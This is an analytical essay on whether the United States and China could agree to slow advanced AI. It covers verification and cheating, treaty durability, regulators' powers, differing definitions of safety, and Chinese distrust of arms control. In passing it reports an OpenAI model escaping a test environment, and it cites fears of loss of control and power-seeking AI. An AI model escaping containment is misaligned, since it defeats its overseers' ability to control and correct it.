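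China has kept some agreements better than others. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye counted far fewer Chinese break-ins by the following year, though the decline had begun before the promise. In late 2018, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement. In a January 2020 trade deal, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount.

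An environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol, worked better. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas banned under the treaty, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China, where makers of insulating foam appeared to be using the gas illegally. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

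That breach seems to have come from small manufacturers. Foreign instruments could measure it without China's permission, and China gave up little by stopping it. A secret AI project, by contrast, would probably have government backing, satellites might miss it, and the reward for success could be enormous. China might therefore cheat on an AI treaty even if it keeps many others.

A closed political system also makes cheating harder to discover. Journalists, lawsuits, congressional hearings and employees' open letters reveal much about American laboratories, while Chinese censors can suppress most comparable disclosures. Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of coming to light in the United States and a 20% chance in China. In the RAND example with G = 1.2 and c = 0.2, a penalty of 0.8 would deter an American breach, but a Chinese breach would require a penalty of 3.8, almost five times as large.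 A treaty with the same penalties and inspections for both countries could then restrain only the Americans. Washington would therefore have good reason to ask for sensors and chip tracking, which don't depend on a free press.

Chinese officials may think the difference is smaller, because they believe American spies already see a great deal. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence of NSA attacks on the country's National Time Service Center going back to 2022 (Jiang 2026, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes trust between the two countries on cybersecurity as very low.

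Dodge and Hochberg also assume that American law would make the laboratories comply. As of December 2026, no federal law limits how quickly they may develop AI. Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that rules don't fully restrain Western companies either. For example, Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI had nominally banned the region.

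Ideological enemies have kept agreements for decades when they could detect violations and had to give up little. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed with ten other countries, bans military bases on the continent and lets members with full voting rights inspect any station. It is still in force, and China joined in 1983. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most forbidden tests with its own instruments and could keep testing underground. A slowdown in AI would require both sides to give up much more, with less certainty about what the other was doing.

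### Promises that outlast a leader

If all 100 American senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 by 71 to 26. An AI treaty would need similar support from both parties.

Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did with the SALT I missile freeze in 1972. Federal law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before a president accepts militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons, though it is unclear whether a commercial AI model would count as a weapon. For anything else, a president can make a political promise alone, but the next president can drop it.

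US presidents have repeatedly reversed their predecessors' decisions on international agreements. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. In 2018 Trump also withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. AI policy can change just as abruptly. In May 2025, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's rule on worldwide AI exports two days before it would have taken effect.

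Frequent elections matter most for an agreement that has to last. The halt that MIRI proposes might have to last decades, and a 20-year agreement would face five US presidential elections. If each election brought a 20% chance of withdrawal, the agreement would have a 33% chance of surviving all five.

China's leadership has changed less often. Xi has ruled since 2012, he abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and the legislative committee that ratifies treaties follows the party's lead. He could therefore approve an AI treaty quickly, but no court or opposition party could hold him to it. His eventual departure could also put the treaty at risk. In a later study of alliances, Leeds and two colleagues found that non-democracies became more likely to break their promises when a new leader depended on different supporters from the last one, while such changes made little difference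 in democracies. The American reversals on Paris and Iran do not fit that pattern well, so neither country can safely assume that a treaty will outlast the other's current leader.

An agreement would need different protections against American withdrawal and secret Chinese cheating. The United States has usually left arms control treaties openly and with notice, which gives the other side some time to respond. Long notice periods and benefits that a country loses if it withdraws would help with this risk. US officials fear that China would cheat secretly, leaving them no time to respond, and only monitoring would help with a hidden Chinese project.

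### Who could bind the laboratories

A ratified treaty might not bind an American company. In 2008 the Supreme Court confirmed that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty limiting AI training would almost certainly need such a law.

The US federal government now relies mainly on cooperation from companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting them to let the government test powerful new models 30 days before release. An earlier version said 90 days, but he cancelled the signing hours beforehand because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

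The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute. It has voluntary agreements with five leading companies and cannot stop a release. Its position is also politically weak. Asia Society reports that in April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

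The US government can act forcefully against a single company. In June the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5, and Dodge and Hochberg say that the department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release. But export law governs who may receive a technology, so it would be a doubtful basis for limiting how much computing power an American company uses at home to train a model it never releases.

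Congress could pass a law better suited to an agreement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, the power a joint slowdown would require. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the American lead by any published measurement.

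After an OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July, Trump said, "We're looking at controls," but added that he didn't want restrictions to leave the United States second to China, which he said had "virtually no controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls After OpenAI Model*). In fact, Chinese companies generally have to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. His claim is more accurate for research, because the rules that took effect in 2023 exempt generative AI that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Neither country's rules do much to control a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

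Beijing can restrain its companies without a new law. It discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200 chips and restricted their top researchers' travel, and it could probably order them to stop a training run as quickly. The hard part would be deciding what to forbid and finding out whether the companies had complied.

Asia Society describes a system in which many agencies handle part of the problem:

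- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content, algorithms and data.
- The industry ministry sets technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans computing infrastructure.
- Two security ministries deal with cybercrime and espionage.
- The armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate channel of their own.

No Chinese agency combines skill in testing the most advanced models with authority over the other agencies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of research institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Asia Society considers this fragmentation deliberate, since Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one. Chinese diplomats can discuss principles abroad but cannot direct the agencies that would have to carry them out.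 Companies have also reportedly resisted attempts to inventory their data.

Much depends on what information reaches Xi. Tong Zhao writes in *View From Beijing* (2020) that arms control experts have little say in China's centralised system and that the top leader's approval is key. Even if Xi approved an AI agreement, he would need specialists to tell him whether Chinese laboratories were complying.

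Asia Society sees the same "expertise-authority gap" in both countries and expects any cooperative system to take at least one to two years to develop. The problem is less technical than this suggests, because a determined president or party leader could give a testing agency new powers much faster, though so far neither has wanted to.

### Two official meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials apply it to political stability as well as to faulty software. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard set a test for these requirements, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from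 a separate list of forbidden questions. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society.

Another Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is much closer to Western work on dangerous AI. The framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee helped issue in September 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and grades risks by severity.

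American officials have moved away from the word "safety". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead. The government still tests models for dangerous abilities, and it also has political concerns about them. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and CAISI has tested Chinese models for Communist Party narratives. Unlike the Chinese rules, which cover services offered to the public, the American order covers only government purchases.

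| Danger | Chinese government | American government |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed in the 2025 framework | Main subject of the June 2026 order |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Listed in the 2025 framework | Nuclear laboratories have run classified tests on Anthropic's models since 2024 |
| Loss of control | Listed in the 2025 framework | Treasury Secretary Bessent has named runaway AI as a key risk |
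| Political content | Rules for all public services | Rules for federal purchases |

The two governments could leave political content out of a joint test and keep their own rules on it at home. American companies would not accept a safety certificate that depended on their models' answers about the Chinese Communist Party, and the Constitution would probably bar the US government from requiring one. An agreement to make AI "safe" without defining the term would cause more trouble, because Beijing could treat political censorship as compliance and Washington could treat it as a breach.

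Beijing's desire for political control may also make it cautious about advanced AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that nobody knows how well a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would conform to Chinese ideological demands. If Beijing doubted that it could control such models, it might concentrate on putting adequate AI into factories and the military. China might then slow down at the frontier without any agreement, though *Before parity* predicts that it would also try to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages.

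Slowing work on AGI would suit China's stated aims. Xi has told the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. A government with such aims has less to lose by slowing down, provided it believes its rival won't use AGI against it.

### The fear of living under the rival's AI

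In May 2025 US Vice President J.D. Vance called AI an "arms race" and said that a pause for safety might leave the United States "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China), according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race*. He was describing a loss of political freedom, which is much worse than lost sales.

Chinese officials have a similar fear. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. Jiang draws a parallel with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which he says played a part in the war in Ukraine and in protests in Iran. Elon Musk, an American businessman, could decide whether people in another country had a connection, which Jiang calls a fundamental challenge to digital sovereignty. China's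 government objected to this use of commercial satellites in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. The party would find a private American laboratory with a superintelligence far more alarming than a satellite network.

These fears make coming second in AI seem more dangerous than coming second in an ordinary technology, where a country can buy the product and catch up later. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace today's system of independent powers with a hierarchy under its control. The loser might then have to live by the winner's values permanently.

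In the RAND model, fear of a rival's values lowers B, the payoff for coming second. With A = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 2, a country holds back when B is 4 if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will too. If B falls to 1, it has to be at least 90% sure. If B is below zero, meaning that coming second is worse than nobody building AGI, the country will race even if it is certain that its rival would hold back.

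The Communist Party would be unlikely to accept the risk of losing power in return for a promised share of the winner's profits, though such a promise may persuade a government that fears poverty. Promises not to interfere in each other's politics address the fear of losing power more directly, but a dominant winner could break them just as easily.

The fear is also stronger than present technology justifies. American companies already run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers and can retrain them to give different answers, so using a rival's chatbot doesn't take away a country's independence. The danger that Vance and Jiang describe grows with dependence on a foreign supplier, and it becomes extreme only if AI gives one country overwhelming power. An agreement that kept either side from gaining such power would reduce the fear that makes agreement difficult, but the two countries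 would have to reach it while still afraid.

### Chinese doubts about agreements with a stronger power

Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) that China's strategists are mostly unfamiliar with arms control and deeply sceptical of it. They see it as a tool that stronger countries often use to undermine the security of weaker ones, and they don't expect it to stabilise relations with Washington. He also thought that the Chinese bureaucracy lacked the expertise to make its own concrete proposals.

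Other research supports him. Scholars who had traced a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control reported in War on the Rocks that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap, meant to lock in US superiority and weaken China's deterrent. Trump's first-term effort to bring China into nuclear talks with Russia did little to change their minds. Zhao said at the time that China considered the effort "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile", according to The Japan Times (2020), and Beijing concluded that Trump's real aim was to dissolve the existing limits on American and Russian weapons.

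The end of the Cold War adds to the suspicion. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls telling a meeting in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but the Chinese Communist Party is determined to avoid the same fate and may be reluctant to pursue similar agreements.

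Most of this evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and some of it is six years old. Official Chinese policy has since become more active. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, from the American research group Jamestown Foundation, says the white paper of November 2025 was China's first on arms control in two decades. The foundation observes that China now presents itself as a maker of arms control rules but accepts transparency selectively and on its own terms. Jiang says the white paper was also the first to include a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI. He explains that Beijing blames rising danger more on the "unilateralism of specific countries" than on the technologies themselves, a view that makes American restraint the natural remedy.

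American AI proposals meet the same distrust. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. It did so less than two months after the summit, with the rule on rented computing. Whatever the reason for the rule, it gave Chinese sceptics new evidence that talking about safety would not protect China from further restrictions.

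Chinese strategists distrust limits because China is behind, while Trump rejects them because he thinks the United States is well ahead and sees cooperation as a way to lose that lead. As the summit ended, he said he did not want to "integrate" with China on AI, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). If China caught up, its strategists would have less reason to fear a trap, but Trump would worry even more about coming second, so waiting for the two countries to become equal would not solve the problem by itself.

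The design of a limit could somewhat affect how acceptable it is to each country. A freeze on computing power would confirm Chinese suspicions. A ceiling on the capability of the best models would restrict American companies first, because they would reach it first, and would let China catch up. Beijing would probably find a ceiling more acceptable, but Washington would be harder to persuade. Combining a hardware limit with a capability ceiling would require each country to give up something it values.

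American politics makes such a bargain harder to reach. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that invoking "China" could get almost any proposal approved. An official who proposes giving China a chance to catch up has to argue against the same concern about China that helps other proposals win approval.

### Agreements without shared values

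The US and Chinese governments can both fear an AI that nobody controls without approving of each other's politics. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails.

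Trump and Xi have both publicly acknowledged the danger. At the Shenzhen summit where Xi called for human control of AI, Trump said the technology had harmful elements that required careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The incident channel they promised in September does not require them to share an ideology.

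The United States and China have not yet agreed on limits to advanced AI, despite their common interest in them. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither Trump nor Xi signed, as Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had come to recognise the need to manage shared dangers. Trump told the same assembly that the people warning of AI disaster were those who had exaggerated global warming. Because he doubts the danger, he has little reason to give anything up to avoid it. He promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, but he also said he would not "stifle growth", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

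Overlapping lists of technical risks are a more practical place to start. Asia Society thinks that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, since neither country wants others to gain these abilities. Cyberattacks are also on both lists, but each government accuses the other of hacking it, so the experts would have to discuss a danger their own colleagues may be creating. *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

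Some exchanges would run into distrust even on these subjects. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't judge a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Because American laboratories cooperate closely with their government, they look to Beijing like part of the American security services. Joint tests of open-weight models would avoid part of this problem.

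Jiang proposes several agreements about military conduct that would work between governments that dislike each other. The two countries would:

- promise not to attack or feed false data to AI in each other's nuclear command systems
- keep nuclear weapons off unmanned craft, beginning with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea
- agree how to handle accidents involving unmanned equipment, perhaps on the model of civil aviation investigations.

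He admits that such measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances. They are feasible largely because neither side would have to slow its AI research or accept the other's idea of a good society. Limiting the race to AGI would be harder, because a government would agree to it only if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared its rival.
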